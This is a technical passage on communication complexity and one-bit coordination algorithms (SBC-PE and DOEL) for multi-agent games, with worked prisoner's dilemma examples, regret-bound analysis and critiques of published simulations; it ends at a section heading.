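The agents can always solve the problem by brute force. They agree on an order of all the joint actions and go through them one by one. At each joint action, every agent broadcasts its payoff as a binary number, one digit per round, while they all keep repeating their actions. If a payoff has $c$ digits, this takes

$$c \cdot 2^n$$

rounds. Afterwards everyone knows the entire game, and the agents can pick any target they like, with an agreed rule for breaking ties. Seven digits are enough to state a payoff to within 0.01. The two agents in the prisoner's dilemma would need 28 rounds, after which both would know that mutual cooperation has the highest welfare.

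The table compares the lower bound from the project game with this scheme at seven digits per payoff. In both columns, each agent communicates only by broadcasting one bit per round.

| Agents | Joint actions | Rounds that no deterministic scheme can beat in the project game | Rounds to broadcast every payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 1 | 112 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 26 | 7,168 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 13,108 | 7.3 million |
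| 40 | about 1.1 trillion | 6.9 billion | 7.7 trillion |

An agent can state a payoff to within 0.05 with five binary digits, but it needs about 740 random bits if each bit's probability of being 1 equals the payoff. SBC-PE uses random bits, and Kiremitci and colleagues set the length of its exploration phase by weighing the losses from exploring against the risk of misjudging a joint action.

### The highest welfare

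Babichenko proves a tight bound on the number of rounds needed to reach an outcome with the highest welfare. The ratio between the upper and lower bounds approaches 1 as the number of agents grows. A short counting argument shows how brute force can come this close to the best possible scheme.

Suppose every payoff is 0 or 1, so that an agent's payoff is simply its satisfaction bit. Trying each joint action once and broadcasting the bits takes $2^n$ rounds. Now consider only games in which exactly half of the agents are satisfied at every joint action, and fix in advance who is satisfied at the first one. The number of such games is

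$$\binom{n}{n/2}^{2^n-1}.$$

No two of these games can lead to the same exchange of bits. Suppose games $G$ and $H$ did, and the agents settled on joint action $a$ in both. Some agent $j$ has different payoffs in the two games, $g_j$ and $h_j$. If agent $j$ has its payoffs from $H$ and everyone else has theirs from $G$, the exchange stays the same, so the agents still choose $a$. The number of satisfied agents is now $n/2 + h_j - g_j$, which $a$ must maximise. If agent $j$ instead has its payoffs from $G$ and the others have theirs from $H$, the number is $n/2 + g_j - h_j$, and $a$ must maximise that too. Both can be true only if $h_j - g_j$ is the same at every joint action. It is 0 at the first joint action, so it is 0 everywhere, which contradicts the assumption that agent $j$'s payoffs differ.

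There must therefore be at least as many possible exchanges as games. With $n$ bits per round, the agents need at least

$$\frac{2^n-1}{n}\,\log_2\binom{n}{n/2}$$

rounds. For 10 agents this comes to 817 rounds, against 1,024 for brute force. For 20 agents it is about 917,000 against 1,048,576, and the ratio approaches 1 as $n$ grows. In all these games every joint action is equally good, so the agents would be right whatever they chose. They need the time to rule out that some other joint action satisfies one more agent.

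This count applies to deterministic schemes that look for an exact maximum. Agents that randomise or accept less than the maximum still face an exponential wait in the project game. If a shared project exists, it has a welfare of $0.9n$, and every other outcome has at most half of that. Any scheme that reliably gets more than half of the highest welfare would therefore find a shared project if one existed, and the leaders could check the scheme's choice with one bit each.

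The problem stays hard even when the best outcome is unique and far ahead of the rest, the conditions that suit SBC-PE. Disjointness is just as hard, up to a constant factor, when the two sets are known to share at most one item. If there is exactly one shared project, it has twice the welfare of any other outcome. The agents could therefore test for a shared project by running a scheme designed for such games for as long as its guarantee requires, then checking whether both camps like the chosen project. If they don't both like it, no shared project exists.

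### One agent announces its favourite

The difficulty disappears if any Pareto-efficient outcome will do and some agent has a unique favourite. That agent finds its favourite joint action in its own payoff table and announces it, which takes $n$ bits when everyone has two actions, and the others play their parts. The result is Pareto-efficient because every other outcome would make the announcer worse off. Twenty agents need 20 bits, however complicated the game is, and sending them takes 20 rounds even if only the announcer sends anything.

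In the prisoner's dilemma, agent 1 would announce that it will defect and that agent 2 should cooperate. Agent 2 has no reason to cooperate, since it would get less than it can guarantee itself by defecting.

Individual rationality alone requires no communication. Each agent can work out from its own table which strategy gives it the best guarantee, and if all of them play those strategies, each gets at least its guaranteed payoff on average. In the prisoner's dilemma, both would defect. Pareto efficiency alone takes about $n$ bits here, but reaching an outcome with both properties can take exponentially many.

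A small change to the project game confirms this. If we add a bonus of less than 0.01, different for every project, to the payoffs from projects that go ahead, and each camp likes at least one project, then every agent has a unique favourite. The leader of camp 1 can therefore announce an efficient outcome in $n$ bits. But if camp 2 dislikes that project, its leader gets almost nothing and would rather call it off. Finding a project that both leaders accept is as hard as before.

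Even without individual rationality, the problem is hard when payoffs can tie. If the payoffs are only 0 and 1, an agent may be satisfied with millions of joint actions and have no favourite among them. Suppose one camp is satisfied when the joint action is in $S_1$ and the other when it is in $S_2$. If the sets overlap, an outcome that satisfies at most one camp is inefficient, because another would satisfy both. Once the agents have found a Pareto-efficient outcome, they can therefore learn whether the sets overlap by using two more bits to check whether it satisfies both camps. This means that finding any Pareto-efficient outcome again solves disjointness, this time for $2^n$ items. Reducing payoffs to satisfied or not therefore hides the difference between 0.9 and 0.6 and, in the worst case, also makes an efficient outcome harder to find.

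The announcer must also know its own payoffs. Babichenko's survey gives an example in which a single agent has one action that pays 1, and all its others pay 0. Without a payoff table, the agent can only keep trying actions until it finds the one that pays. The same can happen with joint actions. Suppose agent 1 gets 0.9 from one joint action and 0.1 from all the rest, while every other agent always gets 0.5. Only the joint action that pays 0.9 is efficient. If every joint action is equally likely to be the efficient one, 20 agents need more than 500,000 rounds on average to find it. Broadcasting doesn't help, since the agents have nothing useful to send until they happen to play it.

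### When the worst case matters

An exponential bound is no obstacle for a handful of agents. Five agents with two actions each have 32 joint actions, and they can broadcast every payoff to seven binary digits in 224 rounds. The number of joint actions matters more than the number of agents, so two agents with 1,000 actions each face about the same difficulty as 20 agents with two actions each, since both groups have about a million joint actions.

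A worst-case bound can also be far from the time a typical game takes. The search rule of Duffy and colleagues usually found a set of radio channels within a few dozen rounds, although the proven bound for their network was astronomically large. But hard games aren't always rare. Hart and Mansour studied pure Nash equilibrium in games where a coin toss decides each agent's better reply to every combination of the others' actions, and the expected number of bits still grows like $2^n$. The difficulty lies in the games without a pure equilibrium, where the agents have to establish that there is none. That result doesn't carry over to Pareto efficiency. If payoffs are random and have no ties, an agent that knows its own payoff table can announce its favourite outcome, which is Pareto efficient because any other outcome would leave that agent worse off.

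Large groups can avoid the bound if their payoffs have a structure that the agents know. Consider 100 turbines with two settings each, where each turbine's output depends on its own setting and those of four others. The farm has $2^{100}$ joint actions, but each turbine's payoff table has only 32 different entries. If every turbine knows its own table, they can all broadcast their tables simultaneously in 224 rounds, plus 28 rounds to identify the four others that affect each one. The time depends on how many others affect each turbine and hardly at all on the size of the farm. Babichenko points out that communication is easy in any class of games with such short descriptions, because the agents can just send the whole game.

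The agents may then face a computational problem instead. Suppose each agent chooses one of two actions and gets 1 for every neighbour that chooses the other action. Each agent can describe its payoffs in a few bits, but finding the joint action with the highest welfare is max-cut, which is NP-hard. Communication complexity doesn't reflect this difficulty because it measures only the bits exchanged, not the computation required.

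Payoffs can also be simple because agents are interchangeable. If an agent's payoff depends only on its own action and on how many others choose each action, 20 agents with two actions need to broadcast only 40 payoffs each, which takes 280 rounds at seven digits. Maddux, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Finite-time convergence to an ε-efficient Nash equilibrium in potential games*, find a similar advantage for agents that don't exchange their tables. In a potential game, when one agent alone changes its action, a single function of the joint action changes by exactly as much as that agent's payoff. They study log-linear learning, where one agent at a time reconsiders its action and is exponentially more likely to choose one with a higher payoff. They bound the time until the expected value of this function is within ε of its maximum, which is also where welfare is highest if the function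 and welfare are aligned.

Their bound is exponential in the number of agents for potential games in general and polynomial when the agents are interchangeable. Even the polynomial bound can be enormous. With four actions each and a gap of 0.1 between the best and second-best values, it grows as about the 41st power of the number of agents. Reaching only an approximate Nash equilibrium of a potential game is much easier. Babichenko describes a procedure in which one agent at a time makes any change that raises its payoff by more than ε. With payoffs between 0 and 1, $n$ agents can make at most $2n/\varepsilon$ such changes, so 20 agents with $\varepsilon = 0.05$ stop after no more than 800. The equilibrium they reach may be far from the best one.

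## SBC-PE: each agent broadcasts one satisfaction bit

In the rule of Marden and colleagues, an agent accepts a payoff $u_i$ with probability $\varepsilon^{1-u_i}$ and does not share the decision. In Kiremitci and colleagues' algorithm, Single-Bit Coordination Dynamics for Pareto-Efficient Outcomes (SBC-PE), each agent broadcasts this decision as a single bit. SBC-PE has no moods or benchmark payoffs, and its agents stop experimenting after a fixed number of rounds, when each picks one action and plays it from then on. The tradeoff is that every bit has to reach every other agent, which Kiremitci and Sayin call restrictive for networks spread over a large area.

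### The algorithm

Agent $i$ has a weight $w_i$, a threshold $\lambda_i$ and one counter for each of its own actions, starting at zero. All agents use the same $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1 and the same exploration length $K$. In each of the first $K$ rounds, every agent does the following:

- It picks one of its actions uniformly at random and observes its payoff $u_i$.
- If $u_i$ is at or below $\lambda_i$, it broadcasts a 0. Otherwise it broadcasts a 1 with probability $\varepsilon^{1-w_i u_i}$ and a 0 the rest of the time.
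- If all agents, itself included, have sent a 1, it adds 1 to the counter of the action it has just played.

After round $K$, each agent finds the action with the highest count and plays it in all remaining rounds.

Each round, an agent uses the other agents' bits only to check whether they were all 1. Ten agents with two actions each have 1,024 joint actions, but each agent keeps only two counters.

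Each agent's threshold gives it a veto over joint actions, because it can broadcast a 1 only when its payoff exceeds the threshold. With thresholds of 0.3 in the prisoner's dilemma, both agents can broadcast a 1 only in a round of mutual cooperation, whatever $\varepsilon$ is. Thresholds of 0.9 rule out every joint action, so all counters stay at zero and the agents commit to arbitrary actions. Thresholds of 0 rule out no joint action in this game, so the choice among them depends entirely on the random bits. The calculations below for the dilemma use thresholds of 0.

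### Why unanimous 1s favour high welfare

Given the joint action $a$, the agents randomise their bits independently. If $a$ passes every threshold, the probability that all of them send a 1 is therefore a product:

$$\prod_i \varepsilon^{1-w_i u_i(a)} = \varepsilon^{\,n-W(a)}.$$

This is the product that appears when discontent agents settle under the rule of Marden and colleagues, now with weights. Since $\varepsilon$ is below 1, a higher welfare $W(a)$ means a smaller exponent and a higher probability. During exploration the agents play each of the $|A|$ joint actions equally often, so the probability that a given round is a unanimous round at $a$ is

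$$\theta(a) = \frac{\varepsilon^{\,n-W(a)}}{|A|}.$$

Among the unanimous rounds alone, the factors $\varepsilon^n$ and $|A|$ cancel, and joint action $a$ has a share of

$$\frac{\varepsilon^{-W(a)}}{\sum_{b} \varepsilon^{-W(b)}},$$

where the sum runs over the joint actions that pass every threshold. (The base is $\varepsilon$, which is easy to misread as the constant $e$ in the paper's version of this formula. With $e^{-W(a)}$, the best joint action would have the smallest share.)

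In the prisoner's dilemma, let $\varepsilon$ be just below $2^{-7.5}$, or about 0.0055, which gives round numbers.

| Joint action | Welfare | Probability that both send a 1 | Probability per exploration round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual cooperation | 1.6 | 1/8 | 1/32 |
| Each lone defection | 1.2 | 1/64 | 1/256 |
| Mutual defection | 0.6 | 1/1,448 | 1/5,793 |

About one round in 25 is unanimous, and both agents cooperate in four fifths of those. An agent doesn't know whether the other one cooperated, but it cooperated itself in about 90 per cent of the unanimous rounds, so its counter for cooperation soon becomes the largest.

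### What the theorem assumes

Kiremitci and colleagues need $w_i u_i(a)$ to stay below 1, so that $\varepsilon^{1-w_iu_i}$ is a valid probability. They also need a unique best joint action among those that pass every threshold. Let $M$ be the number of joint actions that pass, and $\Delta_1$ the gap in welfare between the best of them and the second best. The last assumption is that, for some $\delta > 0$,

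$$\varepsilon < (M+\delta)^{-1/\Delta_1}.$$

A small $\varepsilon$ matters because agents count their own actions and not joint actions. In the following game, the best outcome is (A, L).

| | Agent 2 plays L | Agent 2 plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays A | 0.8, 0.8 | 0.1, 0.1 |
| Agent 1 plays B | 0.7, 0.7 | 0.7, 0.7 |

At $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the probability that both agents broadcast 1 is 0.76 at (A, L), 0.29 at (A, R) and 0.66 at each outcome where agent 1 plays B. Although (A, L) has the highest probability, agent 1's counter for B grows faster because both B outcomes have a high probability and only one A outcome does. The agents therefore commit to (B, L), with a welfare of 1.4, instead of (A, L), with 1.6. When $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.03, the probability at (A, L) is greater than the sum of the probabilities at the two B outcomes. The theorem requires $\varepsilon$ to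 be below 0.001 because it must also cover less favourable games with the same gap.

The prisoner's dilemma doesn't need the condition, because mutual cooperation gets more approval than mutual defection at every $\varepsilon$, and the two outcomes in which only one agent defects cancel out when the counters are compared.

The gap $\Delta_1$ appears in the exponent, so near-ties require a very small $\varepsilon$. If agent 1 has a weight of 1 and agent 2 a weight of 0.25, agent 1's lone defection beats mutual cooperation by 1.0125 to 1. The theorem then requires $\varepsilon$ below $4^{-80}$, which is less than $10^{-48}$.

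All agents must also use the same $\varepsilon$. Kiremitci and colleagues show in their paper on stochastic games that an agent with a smaller $\varepsilon$ gets a larger weight in the sum that the group maximises. If agent 1 uses 0.0001 in the dilemma and agent 2 uses 0.1, the agents commit, after a long enough exploration, to the outcome in which only agent 1 defects. A selfish agent can also get a larger weight under the rule of Marden and colleagues.

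### From unanimous rounds to a regret bound

The proof starts from a margin of error,

$$\xi = \frac{\delta}{|A|\,M}\,\varepsilon^{\,n-W_2},$$

where $W_2$ is the second-highest welfare. Writing $a^*$ for the best joint action, Kiremitci and colleagues show that their assumptions imply

$$\theta(a^*) - \xi > \sum_{a \ne a^*} \big(\theta(a) + \xi\big).$$

Suppose that, for every joint action, the observed share of unanimous rounds is within $\xi$ of its expected value. Then the best joint action, $a^*$, has more unanimous rounds than all other joint actions combined. Each agent's counter for its part of $a^*$ includes every unanimous round at $a^*$, while its other counters can include only unanimous rounds at other joint actions. The counter for its part of $a^*$ is therefore the largest, so each agent picks that part without knowing what the others have picked.

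In the dilemma, $M = 4$ and $\Delta_1 = 0.4$. The chosen $\varepsilon$ corresponds to $\delta = 4$, which happens to give the largest margin this game allows, $\xi = 1/256$. The left side of the inequality is $7/256$ and the right side is about $5/256$.

By Hoeffding's inequality, the share for any one joint action misses its expected value by $\xi$ or more with probability at most $2e^{-2K\xi^2}$. The probability that at least one of them misses is therefore at most

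$$\beta = 2M e^{-2K\xi^2}.$$

Let $\Delta$ be the difference in welfare between the best joint action and the worst. Exploration costs at most $K\Delta$, and the risk of a wrong commitment adds at most $\beta T \Delta$. A longer exploration raises the first cost and lowers the second. Their sum is smallest at

$$K = \frac{\ln(4MT\xi^2)}{2\xi^2},$$

which gives the regret bound

$$E[R_T] < \frac{\Delta}{2\xi^2}\left(1 + \ln(4MT\xi^2)\left(1 - \frac{1}{2T\xi^2}\right)\right).$$

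For a fixed game, this grows only with the logarithm of the horizon $T$. The formula for $K$ uses $T$, so the agents have to know in advance how long they will play.

### 180,000 rounds or 40

The formula prescribes about 180,000 rounds of exploration for a million rounds of the dilemma and about 407,000 for a billion, so a horizon a thousand times longer only slightly more than doubles the exploration. If the game had fewer than about 107,000 rounds, exploration would take up all of them.

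Over a million rounds, the bound on regret is about 207,000. Random play throughout would give a regret of 450,000, and permanent mutual defection a million, so the guarantee is useful but weak. It allows a 3.3 per cent chance of a wrong commitment.

The algorithm performs far better than its guarantee. A direct calculation from the probabilities in the table shows that after 1,000 rounds of exploration, the chance that either agent commits to defection is below one in two million. The expected regret is then about 450, nearly all of it from exploring. Hoeffding's inequality gives a loose bound here because it treats a unanimous round as being as unpredictable as a coin toss, while such rounds are rare and their number varies much less. The proof also allows for errors at every joint action, all in the same direction.

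Enumeration, in which the agents broadcast the whole game, is faster still. With ten binary digits per payoff, it takes 40 rounds, at a regret of 18. But the agents need to know more at the start. To agree on an order of all joint actions, they must know how many agents there are, which one each of them is and how many actions each has. They must also know everyone's weights, attribute each bit to its sender and store the whole payoff table. SBC-PE requires none of this while it runs. Agents could even follow it without individual bits, if some device signaled each round whether everyone was content.

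SBC-PE instead needs values for $\varepsilon$ and $K$ that depend on the number of acceptable joint actions, the second-highest welfare, and the gap between it and the highest. Agents that haven't yet learned the game know none of these. If they guess too large an $\varepsilon$, they risk the mistake in the A-and-B game, and if they guess too small a value, unanimous rounds become rare. The only such parameter in enumeration is the number of digits.

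Both methods assume that a joint action always gives the same payoffs. If payoffs fluctuated, enumerating agents would have to repeat each joint action and average the results. SBC-PE would still run, but it would favour variable payoffs over steady ones. At the $\varepsilon$ used here, an agent that always gets 0.6 sends a 1 on 12.5 per cent of rounds, while one that gets 0.8 or 0.2 with equal probability sends a 1 on 18.5 per cent, even though its average payoff is only 0.5.

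### Ten agents

Now suppose there are ten agents with two actions each. The best joint action again gives each agent a payoff of 0.8, the second best has a total payoff 0.4 lower, and the thresholds exclude no joint action. With the most favourable $\varepsilon$ under the theorem, the constants change as follows.

| | Two agents | Ten agents |
|---|---|---|
| Joint actions | 4 | 1,024 |
| $\varepsilon$ | 0.0055 | $2 \times 10^{-8}$ |
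| Margin $\xi$ | 1/256 | $6 \times 10^{-23}$ |
| Factor $1/(2\xi^2)$ | 32,768 | $1.5 \times 10^{44}$ |

The horizon would have to exceed about $10^{45}$ rounds for the prescribed exploration to leave any time to use the result. Loose inequalities are only part of the problem this time, because at this $\varepsilon$ the agents play the best joint action and all send a 1 only once in about $3 \times 10^{18}$ rounds, which is once every 90 years at a billion rounds per second.

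As the group grows, the agents hit the best joint action less often by chance, and when they do, more of them have to send a 1 at the same time. There are also more joint actions whose approvals could add up, so the theorem requires a smaller $\varepsilon$, which makes each 1 rarer. Even in the most favorable game, the assumptions imply that $\xi$ is below $1/(|A|M)$, so the factor in front of the logarithm is above $|A|^2M^2/2$. For ten agents without binding thresholds, that is 550 billion.

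In practice the agents can use a much larger $\varepsilon$ than the theorem allows. Kiremitci and colleagues simulated ten agents with two actions each, random payoffs between 0 and 1, and thresholds of 0.2, varying $\varepsilon$ and the length of exploration. As expected, the agents could end up with less than the highest welfare when $\varepsilon$ was large, but they needed to explore for longer when it was small. Across 20,000 random games, the largest $\varepsilon$ that still led to the best outcome was higher in games with a larger welfare gap.

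Exploration is slow in these games even when $\varepsilon$ is relatively large. Averaged over random payoffs, about one round in 23,500 is unanimous at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and one in 5.5 million at $\varepsilon = 0.01$. Enumeration with ten-digit payoffs takes 10,240 rounds for ten agents. Over that many rounds, agents following SBC-PE at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ would average less than one unanimous round.

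A later simulation is harder to explain. Kiremitci and Sayin ran the same signalling scheme for a million rounds with seven agents, three actions each, random payoffs, no thresholds and an $\varepsilon$ of $10^{-4}$. When every agent heard every bit, average welfare over 50 runs rose quickly and levelled off near the maximum. But by the formula above, seven such agents are unanimous in only one round in 5.6 million, averaged over random games. The best joint action would need a payoff of about 0.94 per agent to produce even ten unanimous rounds in a million, and roughly one random game in a thousand has a joint action that good. Either the single game they used was very unusual, or the simulation differed from its description.

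A blog post, *One Bit to Coordinate Them All* (2026), reports an independent run on an easier problem. Three agents each get 0.95 at one of eight joint actions and 0.05 at the others. After 8,000 rounds, at least 96 of 100 trials pointed to the right joint action at each of three values of $\varepsilon$ between 0.1 and 0.4. With weights of 1, the formula predicts almost no failures well before round 8,000, so the run supports the general mechanism but doesn't confirm its speed.

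### Two equally good outcomes

Suppose two agents each choose X or Y, and each gets 0.8 if they match and 0.6 if they don't. Matching on X and matching on Y are equally good, so the game has no unique best outcome. At the $\varepsilon$ used for the dilemma, both agents broadcast 1 eight times as often after a match as after a mismatch. But each agent's counters for X and Y grow equally fast on average, so chance determines which one is ahead after $K$ rounds.

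Let $N_{XY}$ be the number of unanimous rounds in which agent 1 played X and agent 2 played Y, and similarly for the other pairs. X leads Y on the two agents' counters by

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{agent 1:}\quad & (N_{XX} - N_{YY}) + (N_{XY} - N_{YX}),\\
\text{agent 2:}\quad & (N_{XX} - N_{YY}) - (N_{XY} - N_{YX}).
\end{aligned}$$

If the second bracket is larger in magnitude than the first, one agent commits to X and the other to Y. After a long exploration, this happens in about 22 per cent of runs. Exploring longer doesn't help, because both brackets grow like the square root of $K$. The mismatched agents lose 0.4 in every remaining round, so expected regret grows linearly in $T$ rather than logarithmically.

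Thresholds of 0.6 would prevent this. The agents would never approve a mismatch, so they would always have the same count for X and the same count for Y. They could end up choosing differently only if X and Y were tied.

With three agents, thresholds are not enough. Suppose each agent gets 0.8 if exactly one of them plays Y, and 0.1 otherwise. Three joint actions tie for best, and each agent plays X in two of them. In nearly all unanimous rounds, exactly one agent played Y, so across those rounds every agent played X about twice as often as Y. The longer they explore, the more likely all three are to commit to X and get 0.1 each. Kiremitci and colleagues warn that when several joint actions tie for best, the agents may commit to a joint action that is arbitrarily worse.

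Ties have measure zero when payoffs are random, but they are common when agents are interchangeable. The paper suggests dynamic spectrum access, where wireless devices share radio channels, as an application. Three identical devices sharing three identical channels have six equally good ways to take one channel each. Even if thresholds reject every round with a collision, at least two devices end up on the same channel in about half of all runs, however long they explore.

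According to the paper, if all the agents can see the joint action, they reach one of the best outcomes without the uniqueness assumption or the limit on $\varepsilon$. Each agent can then count the unanimous rounds for each joint action. They all keep the same tally, so they can pick the same winner if they agree on how to break ties. Ten agents would each need up to 1,024 counters instead of two.

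A different commitment rule would solve the channel problem without revealing anyone's actions. Each agent knows which rounds were unanimous and what it played in them, so if all agents repeat their actions from the last unanimous round, they recreate a joint action that everyone approved. The three devices would never collide. However, a single unanimous round would decide the outcome, so in the dilemma the agents would settle on mutual cooperation only about 80 per cent of the time. A smaller $\varepsilon$ would raise that percentage, but a longer exploration wouldn't.

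### Which impossibility results apply

SBC-PE isn't uncoupled and doesn't aim for Nash equilibrium, so Hart and Mas-Colell's 2003 theorem doesn't limit it.

In the variant of the dilemma where agent 2 gets 0.9 for cooperating against a defector, agent 2 sends a 1 after that outcome about 59 per cent of the time instead of 2 per cent. These extra 1s raise agent 1's counter for defection, so agent 1 correctly commits to defecting. Because the bits carry information about payoffs, neither Babichenko's theorem about agents that see only their own payoffs nor the argument against fixed thresholds applies to SBC-PE.

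Babichenko's exponential lower bound on time applies to SBC-PE. It is compatible with logarithmic regret because it describes growth in the number of agents, whereas the regret bound fixes the game and lets $T$ grow. The constant in the regret bound, $1/(2\xi^2)$, grows exponentially with the number of agents. Kiremitci and colleagues call SBC-PE scalable because each agent sends one bit per round, however large the game is. Communication per round does scale well, but learning can take a very large number of rounds. Agents that explore at random play the best joint action only once in $|A|$ rounds on average, which is about a million rounds for 20 agents with two actions each, and they usually need to play it many times before they all happen to send a 1.

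## DOEL: one-bit signals that also check for equilibrium

SBC-PE can settle on an outcome that some agent could gain by abandoning. In the prisoner's dilemma it leads to mutual cooperation, where either agent could gain 0.15 per round by defecting against a partner that has already committed to cooperate. Kiremitci and colleagues address this in their 2026 extension, Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning (DOEL), by letting an agent send a 1 only if it has little to gain by changing its own strategy. They had already suggested such a check in the SBC-PE paper for agents that can see the joint action. DOEL drops that requirement and also covers games in which actions change a shared state.

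### The signal

In each round of a stochastic game, the agents are in one of finitely many states, and their joint action in that state determines their payoffs and the probabilities of the next state. A wind farm would be an example if today's settings affected tomorrow's blade wear. Under DOEL, all agents see the state, but not each other's actions or payoffs. A strategy now assigns an action to every state. Agent $i$ values a joint strategy $\pi$ by its expected discounted payoff $U_i(\pi)$, which weights a payoff $t$ rounds away by $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma$ below 1.

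Each agent has a tolerance $\tau_i$. It can send a 1 only if

$$U_i(\pi) \ge \max_{\pi_i'} U_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) - \tau_i,$$

where $\pi_{-i}$ stands for the others' strategies. If this condition holds, it sends a 1 with probability

$$\varepsilon^{\,w_i\,(C_i - g_i(U_i(\pi)))}$$

and a 0 the rest of the time. The constant $C_i$ is large enough to make this a valid probability, and $g_i$ is an increasing function that the designer chooses. Welfare is now $W(\pi) = \sum_i w_i\, g_i(U_i(\pi))$. If $g_i$ leaves values unchanged, this is the usual sum. If $g_i$ is the logarithm and the weights are equal, the agents maximise the product of their values, which penalises inequality.

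As in SBC-PE, the agents' probabilities of sending a 1 multiply, so unanimous 1s are more likely when welfare is high. Under the new condition, they can occur only at joint strategies where no agent could gain more than its tolerance by switching.

### Three tolerances in the prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma is a stochastic game with a single state. With a discount factor of 0, an agent's value is its payoff in one round. Under mutual cooperation, each agent could gain 0.15 by defecting. When only one agent defects, the cooperator could gain 0.05 by also defecting, and the defector could gain nothing by switching. Under mutual defection, neither agent could gain by switching.

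| Tolerance | Outcomes that pass | Best of these | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | All four | Mutual cooperation | 1.6 |
| 0.1 | Lone defections, mutual defection | Either lone defection | 1.2 |
| 0.01 | Mutual defection | Mutual defection | 0.6 |

A higher tolerance allows higher welfare but leaves the agents with more reason to break away. (Tolerances apply to discounted sums, so their meaning depends on the discount factor. At $\gamma = 0.8$ every gain from switching is five times as large, and a tolerance of 0.2 leaves only mutual defection.)

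DOEL, like SBC-PE, assumes a unique best outcome, but at a tolerance of 0.1 the two lone defections tie for best. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is again 0.0055 and the agents know their values exactly. If they explore 10,000 times, one of the lone defections usually gets ahead by chance, and they commit to it in about five runs out of six. If they explore a million times, both end up defecting in about 95 per cent of runs. On average, the lone defections add equally to each agent's counters for cooperation and defection, but the rare unanimous 1s after mutual defection add only to the counters for defection. Longer exploration therefore lowers expected welfare from about 1.1 to 0.63.

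### Learning in phases

A single round can't tell an agent how its strategy does in every state, or how well another strategy would have done. DOEL therefore divides exploration into phases of $K$ rounds:

- Each agent picks one of its strategies uniformly at random and keeps it for the whole phase, except that in each round it acts at random with a small probability $\eta$.
- After the phase, each agent estimates the value of its own strategy and of its best reply from its record of states, actions and payoffs. It then broadcasts its bit.

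As in SBC-PE, each agent counts the unanimous 1s for each of its own strategies, and after a fixed number of phases it commits to the strategy with the highest count.

Because the others keep their strategies during a phase, each agent faces a Markov decision process, a standard problem for a single decision-maker. Let $\bar r(s,a)$ be the agent's average payoff from action $a$ in state $s$, and $\bar p(s' \mid s,a)$ the probability that state $s'$ follows. The value of its best reply satisfies Bellman's equation:

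$$v^*(s) = \max_a \Big[\bar r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \bar p(s' \mid s,a)\, v^*(s')\Big].$$

To compute the value of its own strategy, the agent solves the same equation with its action in place of the maximum. It can estimate $\bar r$ and $\bar p$ from its record, or use a method such as Q-learning that doesn't need them. Different agents may use different methods.

In the one-state dilemma, a phase resembles a day of regret testing. With $K = 200$ and $\eta = 0.1$, an agent exploring cooperation randomly defects in about ten rounds and compares its average payoffs from the two actions. Unlike a regret tester, which does not share the result, a DOEL agent uses it to decide what to broadcast.

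In the online version, the agents both explore and use what they have learned, without needing to know the horizon. At the start of phase $k$, each of the $n$ agents broadcasts an extra bit, which is 1 with probability $\min(1, c/(nk))$. If anyone sends a 1, all of them explore, which becomes rarer as $k$ grows but never stops for good. Otherwise, they all play the strategies with the highest counts so far.

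### The regret bounds

Kiremitci and colleagues compare the agents' welfare with that of the best equilibrium within the tolerances. For both versions they state a bound of the form

$$E[R_T] \le C_1 + C_2 \log T + \bar C\, \eta\, T,$$

with different constants $C_1$ and $C_2$. The assumptions are as follows:

- At least one joint strategy passes every agent's test, and exactly one of those has the highest welfare.
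- The signalling parameter $\varepsilon$ is small enough for the gap between the best and the second best, as in SBC-PE.
- No joint strategy lies exactly at the edge of a tolerance.
- The functions $g_i$ have bounded slopes, so the logarithm is allowed only if values stay away from zero.
- Phases are long enough for accurate estimates.

The last term of the bound grows linearly because agents judge strategies while the others sometimes act at random. The strategy that looks best during this period may not be best once the random actions stop, and the resulting loss recurs in every later round. In the dilemma, $\bar C$ is 7.6, so at $\eta = 0.1$ the term allows a loss of 0.76 per round, more than the 0.45 that agents lose by playing at random throughout. The actual loss at a tolerance of 0.2 is zero because the random actions don't change which outcome is best.

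The proof also assumes that random actions don't change which strategies pass the test. At $\eta = 0.05$, a lone cooperator's gain from switching appears to be 0.0525 instead of 0.05. With a tolerance of 0.052, the agents therefore reject both lone defections and commit to mutual defection, where they earn 0.6 less per round than the benchmark. The linear term allows a loss of only 0.38, so the bound as stated fails in this game and needs the further assumption that the same strategies pass with and without the random actions.

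The constants are even larger than those of SBC-PE. With perfect estimates and a tolerance of 0.2, the formula gives 2.3 million phases for a million rounds of the dilemma. If a phase has 200 rounds, exploration takes up the whole horizon unless the horizon exceeds about 620 million rounds. If the agents act at random in one round out of ten, the estimates must also be accurate to about 0.0004. An agent that simply averages its payoffs would need millions of rounds per phase to reach that accuracy.

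### The simulations

Kiremitci and colleagues tested both versions in random games with three agents, three states and three actions per agent. Each agent had 27 strategies, so there were 19,683 joint strategies. The discount factor was 0.8, and they averaged the results over 50 runs. Agents explored for a million phases in the explore-then-commit version and for about 620,000 of the million phases in the online version.

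One experiment used unlimited tolerances, so the agents only had to maximise welfare. Phases had 200 rounds, with no random actions. The researchers generated the payoffs so that a single joint strategy was best for the group, but at least one agent could do much better under another. The welfare the agents would get if they committed to their current favourites rose quickly and levelled off near the maximum, both when welfare was the sum of values and when it was the product. The online version improved more gradually.

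The other experiment used a tolerance of 0.001, random actions with probability 0.15 and phases of 250 rounds. The games had several pure equilibria, and the joint strategy with the highest welfare wasn't one of them. Welfare rose toward that of the best equilibrium.

The first experiment is weak evidence for the theorems, because its $\varepsilon$ was much larger than they normally allow. For the sum of values, it was about 0.79. At that value, the theorems require the best joint strategy to beat the second best by about 43, out of a possible total of 150 (50 per agent). Random payoffs would rarely produce such a gap among 19,683 joint strategies. Each joint strategy also came up only about 51 times in a million phases, so the counters can't have measured them individually. The agents probably succeeded because the strategies in the best combination also did fairly well in many others.

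Larger games would be much harder because the number of strategies grows exponentially with the number of states. With ten states, each agent would have 59,049 strategies, and three agents would have about 200 trillion joint strategies.

### Why the 2003 theorem doesn't rule this out

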